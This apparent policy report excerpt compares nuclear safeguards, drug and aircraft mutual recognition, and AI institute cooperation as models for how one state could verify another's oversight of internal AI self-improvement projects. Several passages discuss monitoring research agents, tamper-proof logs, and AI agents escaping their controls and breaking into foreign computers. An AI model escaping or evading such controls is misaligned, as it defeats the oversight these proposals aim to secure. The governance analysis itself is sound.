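Cole's Latinatom was eventually created, although it was smaller than Euratom and followed a political settlement between its two members, Argentina and Brazil. The two countries had long competed for prestige and regional influence. Each was suspicious of the other's nuclear programme, as Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge note, and neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dunlap, in a doctoral dissertation on the two programmes, finds that the competition was particularly strong from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when military governments were in power and both countries were trying to master every stage of making nuclear fuel.

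*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes Argentina and Brazil as "rivals rather than mortal enemies" throughout their relationship. Their most bitter quarrel of the period was over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná River, which they settled in a 1979 agreement with Paraguay. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation accord, though neither country renounced nuclear weapons. Technical experts from the two countries then met informally. Elected presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. They got on well and jointly committed their countries to peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

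From 1987 Argentina and Brazil let delegations from each other visit their most sensitive sites, the uranium enrichment plants. The governments asked for formal inspections only after several years of these visits. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who helped to design the inspections and later worked for ABACC, described these steps in a 1996 talk (Marzo, in *Afternoon Session*). In July 1990 the two governments asked their technical staff to write a common set of accounting rules. The staff expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, and nobody had mentioned a new agency or the IAEA. The presidents announced the common system that November. In January 1991 the countries exchanged lists of their plants and nuclear material, and inspections began before a treaty required them.

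The July 1991 treaty banned nuclear weapons in both countries and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the common system. According to ABACC's *Regional Arrangements* (2004), ratification by both congresses gave the treaty the force of law in both countries. It took effect on 12 December, and the next day the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA.

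ABACC is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for State A and State B than it first appears. By the time Argentina and Brazil opened their enrichment plants to each other, they had already settled their main dispute, changed their governments and spent years getting to know each other's engineers. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director of ABACC, told Dunlap that trust began among the engineers and technicians and only later reached the politicians. Her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto was more hopeful that other regions could copy parts of the system, but he too thought it would be hard where confidence was lower or where one side already had nuclear weapons.

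### How ABACC inspects

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants. In 1996 it had a list of about 70 inspectors, roughly half from each country. They kept their ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and worked for ABACC when it called on them. Marzo said that ABACC tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who would look mainly at the accounts and measurements, with someone who knew the type of plant being inspected well enough to notice a change in its design. Each country's laboratories analysed samples from the other. Transporting the samples was slow and expensive, but ABACC could not afford its own laboratories.

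Argentina and Brazil also share the management of ABACC equally. Each country has two officials on the commission that oversees it, and at the time of Marzo's talk the post of secretary alternated between the countries every year. Before an unannounced inspection in Brazil, the Argentine planning officer would tell Marzo only that one was likely within the next four weeks, and Marzo would hear nothing more until it was over. When the inspectors arrived at the plant, the operator could delay them for no more than two hours.

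One of the plants was on a Brazilian naval base. ABACC's safeguards are unusual because they cover all nuclear activities, including military ones, while safeguards under INFCIRC/153 cover only peaceful activities. Inspectors had trouble with military secrecy and the chain of command, but they gained access. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), known as INFCIRC/435, has the same wide coverage, with a special procedure for fuel used in submarines and other vehicles. State B would want to cite this precedent if State A tried to exempt a project by calling it military.

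Marzo's account of a failed inspection shows how a small body can resolve a problem quickly. A plant operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information, and they reported that they could reach no conclusion about the plant. ABACC informed its commission, the commission member from the foreign ministry told the minister, and the minister told the president, who ordered the operator's superiors to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose Board might not meet for three months and could take years to resolve a problem. But ABACC's speed depended on a president who wanted it to succeed, and Marzo did not know what would happen if relations between the countries went bad.

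ABACC remains small, with a budget of roughly $5 million a year that the two countries share equally. In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections and 70 visits to check plant designs, according to Dunlap. It also reports its conclusions to OPANAL, the organisation responsible for Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone (Marzo, 2025).

### Four parties and two conclusions

The four-party agreement took effect in March 1994. ABACC collects the two countries' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA its own inspection reports. Under the guiding principles in INFCIRC/435, ABACC and the IAEA are each to reach "its own independent conclusions", work jointly wherever feasible and avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo said that independence conflicts with avoiding duplication, and that this made daily work difficult.

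INFCIRC/435 keeps the IAEA and the regional inspectorate slightly more separate than Euratom's agreement does. Euratom and the IAEA examine a plant's design together and record an agreed result, whereas ABACC and the IAEA each examine it. INFCIRC/435 also lacks Euratom's rule that IAEA inspectors should watch whenever watching is enough. When the four parties signed it, the IAEA had already seen that rule work badly for many years.

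Marzo complained that coordination between the IAEA and ABACC was very weak in the first two years. Five or six inspectors might turn up at a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of natural uranium. IAEA inspectors brought their own radiation analysers from Vienna because they wanted to be independent, and borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. Each organisation put its own seal on the same container. The first joint guidelines, still under negotiation in 1996, were mostly about using common seals that both could read.

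He had a point about the expense, but the IAEA's caution is understandable. It had recently been verifying South Africa's first declaration when the country's government announced that it had built and then dismantled nuclear weapons. The IAEA set no time limit for checking whether Argentina and Brazil had declared everything. ABACC's own analyser is adequate only if the IAEA has calibrated it, as Marzo accepted.

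### Can ABACC replace the Additional Protocol?

The hardest dispute concerned the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activity. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, tightened its rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology in June 2011, when Argentina and Brazil had not adopted the protocol. Under the new rules, a buyer was to have the protocol in force or, until then, be implementing suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including a regional accounting and control arrangement, of which ABACC was the obvious example. Argentina and Brazil both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that required the protocol with no alternative.

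Their supporters have a reasonable case. ABACC's inspectors know the technology and come from the country with the most reason to worry about a violation. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes its inspections as strict, with the IAEA taking part. Argentina and Brazil have also opened military nuclear sites that INFCIRC/153 would have left closed. Both have pressed the nuclear powers for progress on disarmament, and it is awkward for those powers to demand more access than they allow at home.

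ABACC could also sometimes see more than its treaty required. Argentina had stopped building a reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires and did not have to tell ABACC anything about it, because the site held no nuclear material. ABACC asked to visit anyway, and its inspectors confirmed that construction had stopped and found that the plant had been partly dismantled. Marzo thought a neighbour could get such access much more easily than an international body could.

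Marzo admitted that he could not point to any article that gave ABACC the right to investigate a press report of suspicious activity, but he was sure the governments would agree to an investigation if he had good reasons. The Additional Protocol matters most when they would not agree. Marzo also argued that a secret programme would probably come out because the two countries' nuclear community was so small that nearly everyone with the right skills was an adviser or inspector for ABACC. That is some protection, but a government could order the few people involved to keep quiet. Asked whether the IAEA could visit a factory that made centrifuges, which enrich uranium, he said the countries would refuse. The Additional Protocol covers the manufacture of such equipment.

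The IAEA's practice supports the critics. The agency draws its broader conclusion only for states with the protocol in force, and *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) contains no exception for countries with a regional inspectorate. The suppliers' decision made Argentina and Brazil eligible to buy certain technology but gave the IAEA no new access, and the word "pending" suggests that the group regarded the arrangement as a temporary substitute. ABACC is probably as good as the IAEA at checking declared material and better placed at some military sites, but it does not provide the same assurance about undeclared activity.

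The same question came up again in November 2026, over a planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, but only at nuclear installations, and the agreement does not include the protocol. Petronotícias' *Agência Atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita* reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, nevertheless called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". Such short notice gives inspectors a strong power at declared plants but doesn't help them find undeclared ones.

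### The State-level concept

Euratom and ABACC each have a special agreement with the IAEA. For other states, the IAEA also has to decide how much weight to give a competent national system. Since 2004 it has called its method the State-level concept. Its older approach applied standard criteria to each type of plant and paid little attention to the rest of the country. The IAEA now starts with the state as a whole and works out every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb.

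A state with only one reactor could remove used fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant, so one of the IAEA's aims would be to detect reprocessing. Besides counting fuel at the reactor, inspectors might take environmental samples at research institutes and read the state's scientific papers. The analysis is about what the state could do, and the IAEA says it does not judge what the state intends.

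Six "State-specific factors" then influence the plan.

| Factor | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| The type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion | Which measures inspectors can use, and how much priority they give to each kind of diversion |
| The state's nuclear industry and technical abilities | Which routes to a bomb are plausible, and how long they would take |
| The technical capability of the state or regional accounting system | Whether the IAEA can save effort through joint inspections and shared equipment |
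| Whether the IAEA can use particular measures in the state | The choice of remote monitoring, unannounced visits or something else |
| How well the state cooperates | How many checks the IAEA needs, and how long they take |
| The IAEA's past experience there | How it plans and evaluates later checks |

A capable accounting system does little by itself to reduce IAEA inspections. The largest reductions went to states that let the IAEA look beyond their accounts. For a state without the Additional Protocol, the old criteria still largely determine the number of inspections at declared plants, and the IAEA did not expect that number to change from year to year. Once a state has the protocol and the broader conclusion, the IAEA can focus on selected risks each year and inspect less often. EU countries without nuclear weapons came under such an arrangement, and the EU's energy commissioner promised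 them "less prescriptive, more customised" checks once the IAEA had enough confidence in each country, according to World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal*.

Some governments, most prominently Russia, objected that the method was subjective. Two states with identical reactors could receive different numbers of inspections because officials in Vienna had judged one to be more cooperative. The IAEA also uses information from third parties, which a hostile government could supply selectively. In 2012 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, asked for an explanation.

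The Secretariat replied in its 2013 report that the six factors were technical and that staff assessed them objectively, without using them to grade states or including "political or other extraneous considerations". Every state with a comprehensive agreement faces the same general objectives, though the detailed ones may differ. The Secretariat also pointed to written internal procedures, better training, oversight within the department and consultation with the state concerned.

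Those precautions are sensible, but the IAEA still has to use judgement. Cooley and Moran, who support the approach, considered scoring states on the factors and decided that the general characteristics could not be meaningfully quantified. The IAEA can count late reports or note whether inspectors got into a building, but it cannot turn "good cooperation" into a number that everyone will accept. Cooley and Moran also limit the effect of a poor assessment. Poor cooperation does not change how a state could obtain material, so it should not change what the IAEA tries to detect. The first response is usually to offer the state training, and extra checks follow only if they are needed.

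A state can predict the effect of fixed rules and check whether an inspector has followed them, but it can also plan around them. Marzo had complained that INFCIRC/153 already left the IAEA's inspection effort "arbitrary", and ABACC wrote firmer criteria for the frequency of its own visits. State B would face the same choice between fixed rules and judgement when deciding how closely to examine State A's regulator, and State A would probably call any unfavourable judgement political.

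### What made less checking possible

The IAEA reduced its effort most where it had a partner that could do the work to its standards. Euratom had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories, and inspectors who were sometimes in a plant continuously. INFCIRC/435 entitles ABACC to terms as good as those of any regional system with comparable "functional independence and technical effectiveness". A regulator that takes orders from the developer would not meet the independence requirement, even if it had the technical expertise.

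The relief is also conditional, because under INFCIRC/193 the agreed ceiling on the IAEA's inspections at a plant applies only while Euratom keeps sending its reports and carries out its own share of the inspections there. State B could copy this condition quite easily by accepting State A's tests only as long as State A's regulator kept a specified number of staff at the project and delivered its results on time.

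Through these changes, the IAEA kept the checks that would let it discover its partner's errors. Under both regional agreements, it normally takes its samples from the same randomly selected items as the regional body, so the partner cannot choose which items it samples. It can use another organisation's instruments, but only after authenticating and calibrating them itself. INFCIRC/193 lets its inspectors do more than observe when something urgent and unforeseen makes this essential. The Board can still find that the IAEA is unable to verify that no diversion has occurred, and the European states cannot take that finding to arbitration.

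Some of this would transfer to AI. State A's regulator could run each safeguard test once, with State B choosing the test cases at random and examining the testing software beforehand. The nuclear industry also has a partial solution to the problem of editable logs. In a "mailbox" system, a plant operator submits time-stamped data and cannot retrieve or alter it afterwards, so inspectors who arrive unannounced can compare the plant with what the operator has already declared. An AI developer could submit its logs in the same way, although this would protect only the logs it submits.

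The national regulator's inspection records are much less useful because they come from the state under inspection. Cooley and Moran think these records could add confidence when the regulator has inspected separately or in more detail than the IAEA. But they found that, more than forty years after INFCIRC/153, the IAEA had not worked out how to use them to save effort without weakening its safeguards.

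## How states recognise each other's product approvals

Regulators of traded goods rely on each other's findings much more than nuclear inspectors do. Nuclear inspectors have been slow to give up their own measurements, even when working with partners they have known for decades. A European patient may take a pill from an American factory that no European inspector has visited, because the EU accepts the American inspection. If review of AI projects worked the same way, State B could read State A's file on a project, confirm that the file was genuine, and do no inspection of its own.

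### What a state can accept

Mutual recognition can mean accepting a foreign authority's test results, its inspections, its approvals or its country's rules. Each leaves the accepting state with different decisions to make.

| What State B accepts | Example | What State B still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | A laboratory in State A tests a radio against State B's limits | What the limits are |
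| Inspections | State A's inspectors report on a medicine factory | Whether to allow the medicine, and what to do about any faults |
| Approvals | State A certifies an aircraft design, and State B issues its own certificate largely on that basis | Which parts of the design to examine for itself |
| Rules | State B admits any product that is legal to sell in State A | Which products to exempt |

Accepting another country's rules takes the most trust and is very rare. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements but only two arrangements for accepting rules, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Australia and New Zealand assume that their safety aims are equivalent except in listed cases, which include hazardous substances, industrial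 chemicals and medicines. Even these two close neighbours therefore do not accept each other's rules for many of the riskiest goods.

Accepting State A's approval of an AI project would be closer to accepting State A's rules than to accepting the aircraft certificate, because the two states have nothing like the detailed, largely matching standards that aviation authorities use.

### What the WTO rules require

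The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers product rules and tests that get in the way of trade. Article 6 requires members to accept the results of each other's testing and inspection "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, "provided they are satisfied" that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. The importing state makes that judgement. It can first ask for consultations on whether the foreign laboratories are competent and will remain so, and it can accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated.

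The remaining recognition provisions in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade are even weaker. They encourage members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and require them to give "positive consideration" to treating foreign rules as equivalent. An importing state could lose a WTO dispute if its tests were stricter than the risk justified or treated foreign goods worse than domestic ones, but real doubts about a foreign laboratory would give it a good defence.

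State A could make little use of these rules because they apply to traded goods, and a model doing research inside its developer's data centre is not an import. The treaty also lists national security among the legitimate reasons for regulating a product, and State B would certainly cite it.

### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The United States and the European Community concluded the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* in 1998, after four years of negotiation. For most of the products it covered, the agreement was meant to let American laboratories test goods against European requirements before they were shipped, and European laboratories do the reverse. Neither side accepted the other's standards. Business leaders lobbied hard for the agreement, and some estimates put the savings at more than $1.5 billion.

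The agreement had separate annexes for six sectors, each with a trial period in which the regulators were supposed to gain confidence in each other. Correia de Brito and colleagues followed what happened to the annexes.

| Sector | Trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 2 years | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 2 years | In operation from December 2000 |
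| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 2 years | Never came into operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, plus a 2-year extension | Defunct by 2003 |
| Manufacturing of medicines | 3 years | Never fully came into operation; replaced in 2017 |

The annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had hoped to help. Telecoms was an easy case because manufacturers already sold the same equipment worldwide and built it to international standards. In 1998 the EU also began to let telecoms manufacturers declare their own products compliant with its rules, so American exporters had less need of an approved laboratory. Mutual recognition therefore went most smoothly in a sector where it no longer mattered much. The boats annex had few users because American boat builders preferred the European certifiers they already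 knew. It lapsed after the EU added noise and emissions requirements to its safety rules.

The electrical safety annex failed because the two sides disagreed over who would check the laboratories. It required the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to rely on European authorities to visit European laboratories. Fifteen member states sent applications, mostly in languages other than English, and the EU passed them on without much review. OSHA rejected some because they were incomplete or because of the language, insisted on making its own visits and began to charge for the work. The European Commission thought this broke the agreement. Correia de Brito and colleagues suspect that a willing committee could have solved the language problem quite easily. That seems right, but OSHA also had a fair complaint, because it was supposed to trust the European authorities' vetting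 and the first evidence it saw suggested that the vetting was poor.

This stemmed from a disagreement about method. The EU lets makers of many electrical products declare them safe and checks them once they are on sale, while OSHA wants an independent laboratory to test them first. The Commission asked the United States to allow the European method, and OSHA invited public comments on the idea in 2008. It rejected the idea in December 2010, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. Twenty-five years after the original agreement, Orgalim (2023), a European industry association, was still asking for talks on recognising tests of machinery and electrical equipment.

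The medicines annex ran into trouble even sooner. The two sides could not agree on a definition of good manufacturing practice, the set of controls that keep medicines pure and at the right strength, so they printed both definitions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to review each European country's laws, structure and practice separately, and to have those countries' officials join it in training and inspections. It said it lacked the money to do this. The work was still unfinished when the three years ended.

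Trade officials had negotiated the package so that gains for American exporters in one sector would balance gains for Europeans in another, but regulators had to carry it out. One FDA official said that the agency had refused to "compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes". Although a president could order a plant operator to cooperate with ABACC, no president can make one regulator believe that another is competent. If the leaders of State A and State B signed a recognition treaty at a summit, their experts might treat it much as the FDA and OSHA treated this one.

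In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's certificates for some 49 types of marine equipment. This later agreement went better, and was relatively easy to reach, because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. In the same year, European Commission staff reviewed the EU's record and concluded that agreements between partners with different rules were no longer worth pursuing.

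### The medicines annex of 2017

The FDA and the EU eventually came to rely on each other's factory inspections, but this required a new text, the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), and a long assessment of the inspectorates.

Preparation began in September 2014, when the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits of member states' inspectorates. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), European auditors visited a country's medicines authority and accompanied its inspectors to a factory to watch them work. They assessed the authority against 78 indicators from an international scheme whose more than 50 members include the FDA. FDA staff watched the audit and then made their own assessment.

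For that assessment, each authority had to send the FDA:

- the full audit report and any corrections that followed from it
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- four factory inspection reports, including the one from the observed inspection
- its procedures for finalising reports and training inspectors, with the training files of the inspectors who had written those four reports
- a list of the factories it oversees

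The FDA looked for an authority with the legal power to inspect, adequate staff and money, trained inspectors, honest handling of conflicts of interest, and the means to act when it found a danger. The authority did not have to use the FDA's procedures. The FDA had two teams for the work and, for each country, 70 days to decide after receiving a translation of the papers. If every decision had taken the full 70 days, the two teams would have needed about two years and eight months for 28 countries.

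The EU had only one authority to assess and approved the FDA in June 2017. On 1 November the FDA recognised its first eight European authorities, the minimum needed for the annex to start on time. The two sides had also agreed that the annex would lapse if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019, provided that every country sent its papers on schedule. The FDA recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* puts the whole effort at five years. Assessments for veterinary medicines took longer, and the FDA completed them on 29 May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

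The United States and the European Union now normally accept each other's routine inspections of domestic drug factories. This reduces duplicate inspections. EU inspectors carried out 129 inspections in the United States in 2016, as FDAnews' *FDA to recognize GMP inspections from eight EU countries* reports, and sometimes the FDA and a European authority both visited the same well-run factory in one year. Since July 2019, European importers have also been able to skip retesting each batch of American-made human medicines if the manufacturer tested it in the United States and certified the results.

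Under Article 8 of the annex, to accept an inspection document is "to rely on the factual findings in such document", a definition that State B could copy. The FDA doesn't have to draw the same conclusion from those facts as a European authority does, and each still decides for itself what is safe enough to sell. If a German inspector reports a contaminated production line, the German authority may issue a statement of non-compliance, which takes the factory's products off the EU market. The FDA might respond to the same report with a warning letter, which is only advisory.

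Either side can still refuse a report if it has specific evidence of a problem, such as inconsistencies in the report or defective medicines on sale, but it must give its reasons. It can ask for a new inspection and carry one out itself if the local authority declines. It can also inspect any factory on the other's territory after giving written notice, although both sides have agreed that this should be exceptional. The local authority may join the visit. Either side can also suspend its recognition of an inspectorate. If an authority goes six years without an audit, the other side may audit it.

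The annex began with the safer cases. It still excludes vaccines, medicines made from human plasma, gene and cell therapies, and medicines in clinical trials. The EU did not let its authorities use FDA inspections of factories in other countries, such as India, until October 2025, and the authorities still decide case by case whether to rely on them.

Trade secrets were a problem too. Until Congress changed the law in 2012, the FDA generally needed a company's written consent to show a foreign government an inspection report containing trade secrets. Now it can share the full report after certifying that the foreign authority can protect the contents and has promised in writing to do so. The FDA has certified the governments of all EU countries. State A would find it much harder to certify State B, because State B's developers would benefit most from any leak.

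The medicines annex is probably the best model for recognising another state's findings without recognising its approvals. It depended, though, on assessors having plenty of ordinary work to examine. Every European inspectorate had a list of factories and a stack of past reports. State A's AI regulator might have handled only two or three large projects, each unlike the last, which is too few for an assessor to learn much from. A five-year assessment would also be useless if AI research methods changed several times before it ended.

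### How aviation authorities validate each other's aircraft

The aviation authority of the country where an airliner is designed issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety standards. Before an airline in another country can register the aircraft there, that country's authority normally has to approve the design too, a step called validation.

Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, the validating authority studies the design, compares the two sets of standards and lists any extra requirements of its own. It then chooses which items to examine closely, usually because they are new, unusual or have caused trouble before. For everything else, it accepts the first authority's finding that the design complies, and then it issues its own certificate. Minor changes to an approved design can go through with almost no review. This process combines acceptance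 and checked findings, as those terms were used earlier for State B.

Which items a validating authority chooses to review depends on what it knows about the product. In 2017 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified, and left the review of much of the design to the FAA. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, and a signal from a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing employees had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A validating authority that focuses on new features would have had little reason to choose MCAS for review.

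MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. On 11 March, the day after the second crash, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Other countries had usually followed the FAA's lead on the safety of American aircraft for half a century, but China grounded this one the same day. EASA followed on 12 March, and most other authorities had acted by the time the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

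The FAA then invited an outside panel, including experts from China's and eight other foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the aircraft. In October 2019 the panel reported that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. Boeing had given the information in fragments to different groups. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had also done much of the certification work, so the FAA's finding that the design complied was partly Boeing's own.

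EASA set its own conditions for letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. It would approve all of Boeing's changes itself rather than leave any to the FAA, and it would review the flight controls beyond MCAS. It also wanted a full understanding of both accidents and adequate training for pilots. Its experts studied the safety analysis, watched pilots respond to failures in simulators and made their own test flights. Canada also sent test pilots. Unlike the FAA, both authorities required a way for the crew to silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency.

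The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and Brazil did so a week later. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021, and China until December 2021. All four authorities could consider the same FAA decision, but they gave it very different weight. Some of China's delay may have been due to its trade dispute with the United States rather than to engineering concerns, but people outside its government cannot easily tell how much.

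EASA could recover from its mistake because it had kept the ability to review aircraft itself. It had engineers who could read Boeing's analysis, pilots who could test the aircraft and the legal power to refuse approval. State B could not recover in this way if it had dismissed its own AI evaluators because State A's regulator had a good record.

### China's C919 in Europe

The C919 is a better guide to how rival states might behave. It is a single-aisle airliner built by Comac, a Chinese state company, to compete with the Boeing 737 and Europe's Airbus A320. China's aviation authority certified it in 2022, and it has carried passengers in China since 2023. Comac and the aviation authority answer to the same government, as State A's developer and regulator might in practice.

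The EU and China have an aviation safety agreement, so EASA could in principle use many of the Chinese findings, but it has done much of the checking itself. EASA pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai around the beginning of 2026, and by July the flights were nearly over (Frank Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). The pilots had deliberately stalled and spun the aircraft and collected data to compare with European standards. Two people familiar with the tests said that the pilots had found no major hardware risks but that certification was not imminent. Flight tests are part of the third of EASA's four steps. EASA has also followed the first deep maintenance checks on C919s in airline service, which should give evidence of how well the aircraft lasts (Chen, 2026, *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*).

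In 2025 EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, estimated that European approval of the C919 was three to six years away. The aircraft still lacked that approval in November 2026, when *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) described European validation as a process of several years. Meanwhile, Chinese airlines were flying the C919 on some international routes, including a daily Air China service to Mongolia.

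Europe's delay in approving the C919 may have technical or political causes. EASA has far less experience of Chinese certification than of American, and after the 737 MAX it has good reason to be thorough even with the FAA. Europe also has an obvious commercial interest in protecting Airbus. China seems to have concluded that the delay is political. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports that slow European approval was said to be the reason for delays to Airbus deliveries in China. State B should expect similar pressure if it is slow to review State A's AI project, and State A will suspect that any delay is meant to help State B's developers catch up.

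Comac has let European pilots test its most important aircraft, the C919, to its limits because European approval is very valuable, both in Europe and elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*, reports that an executive at the group that owns Malaysia Airlines said Western certification would widen the aircraft's opportunities. A rival state's regulator can get deep access when the developer needs something that only that regulator can give.

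### What exists for AI

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act is modelled on ordinary product law. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices and biometric systems, need a certificate from an independent assessment body before they go on sale. A body in another country can do the assessment if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or an equivalent standard. As under the 1998 agreement, the foreign body would test products against European rules.

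Article 39 does not cover State A's project. The assessment bodies examine particular products, while the European Commission itself supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The Act also excludes most research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A model that improves its successor inside the company may be at that stage.

In April 2024 the American and British governments signed an agreement for their AI safety institutes to work together on testing advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists plans to develop a common approach to testing, share information about models' capabilities and risks, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Neither government promised to accept the other's conclusions, and neither institute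 had the power to approve models.

The US and UK AI safety institutes did more than they had promised in late 2024, when they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared and published the results. The tests covered software and AI development, which matter for self-improvement. But the institutes tested finished models. They did not examine how the companies used the models in their own research, which actions the models could take without permission, or whether the companies' monitoring worked.

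In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. They continued to work with each other and with the companies. A technology agreement between the two governments that September again included joint work, but the United States suspended talks on that wider agreement in December over unrelated trade disputes. Even between close allies, cooperation based on a memorandum can depend on the wider relationship between the governments.

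The EU's AI Office and the British institute could go further and recognise each other's evaluation results, as *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests. The paper also suggests that they align their methods for measuring risk so that each can recognise the other's measurements, while remaining free to set thresholds that suit its own priorities and tolerance for risk. Under the medicines annex, too, each side accepts the other's factual findings but makes its own decision.

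When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models but was not a regulator, and the AI Office was a regulator that had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. The researchers advise the two bodies to work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or special access to a model, and to each interpret the results when the methods are uncertain. Both precautions are reasonable, but an assessment of self-improvement inside a company would need such information and access, and its methods would certainly be uncertain. The proposal would therefore leave out most of what State B wants to know.

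None of these arrangements covers a decision to let AI systems improve their successors inside a company. The joint tests come closest, but they involved allies and willing developers.

### What an importer can do that State B cannot

Recognising a trading partner's approvals is less risky because the importing state can still refuse a product later. The FDA can stop a factory's medicines at the border while it investigates, regardless of a European inspector's findings. EASA closed European airspace to the 737 MAX two days after the second crash. The power to refuse did not prevent the deaths in the two crashes, but it let EASA stop relying on a bad approval.

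State B can ban State A's finished model from its market, but a ban would do little about the project itself. It would not stop State A's agents from breaking into computers abroad if they escaped their controls, or protect State B from the consequences if the project gave State A a decisive military advantage.

An importing state's control of its border also gives exporters a reason to cooperate. Comac opened its aircraft to European pilots because it wants to sell in markets that trust their judgment, and American drug factories admit European inspectors for much the same reason. But a developer in State A does not need State B's permission to run an internal project, and may not intend to sell the resulting model in State B. State B would therefore have to offer State A something else in exchange for access, such as equal access to its own projects.

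## Auditing the regulator instead of the project

State B has little leverage over a project that State A's developer runs for its own use, but it has more over the rest of State A's AI industry, which sells products abroad and may depend on imported chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using that trade to make countries supervise AI properly. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit national regulators and certify the countries that met its standards, and its members would restrict AI trade with uncertified countries.

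The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies or projects. State A's regulator would still study the project and decide whether to approve it, and the IAIO would not normally see the plan or the test results. State B would accept the approval because auditors had found State A's regulator competent.

### Standards, licences and trade limits

A group of like-minded states would create the IAIO, which would write minimum standards with national regulators. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that the standards could require.

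| Who needs the licence | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of a particular model | More than 10²⁴ computing operations in training | Describe the data, training and hardware in advance, and have the risks assessed |
| An AI company | More than a set amount of computing for training | Keep systems secure and show a record of following the rules |
| A data centre | More than about 1,000 advanced chips | Account for every chip, turn away unlicensed companies and projects, and report customers who train frontier models |

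Developers have since trained many models with far more than 10²⁴ operations, and Trager and colleagues expected the figure to change. A bigger problem for State B is that such a limit applies to each model separately. State A's agents could run thousands of small experiments, each far below the limit, and find a much better training method before the developer needed a licence for its next model. The developer itself would need a licence throughout, so the regulator could attach conditions about research agents to that licence.

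Certified countries would admit an AI product only if every country in its supply chain was also certified. The rule could extend to ordinary goods. If a carmaker had used a model from an uncertified country to design a car, other countries could refuse the car. Customs officers would have trouble enforcing this, since nobody can tell by looking at a car which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products.

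A country would need a certificate to import advanced chips, but having one would not guarantee a sale. Members would also agree not to make sales that another member had refused.

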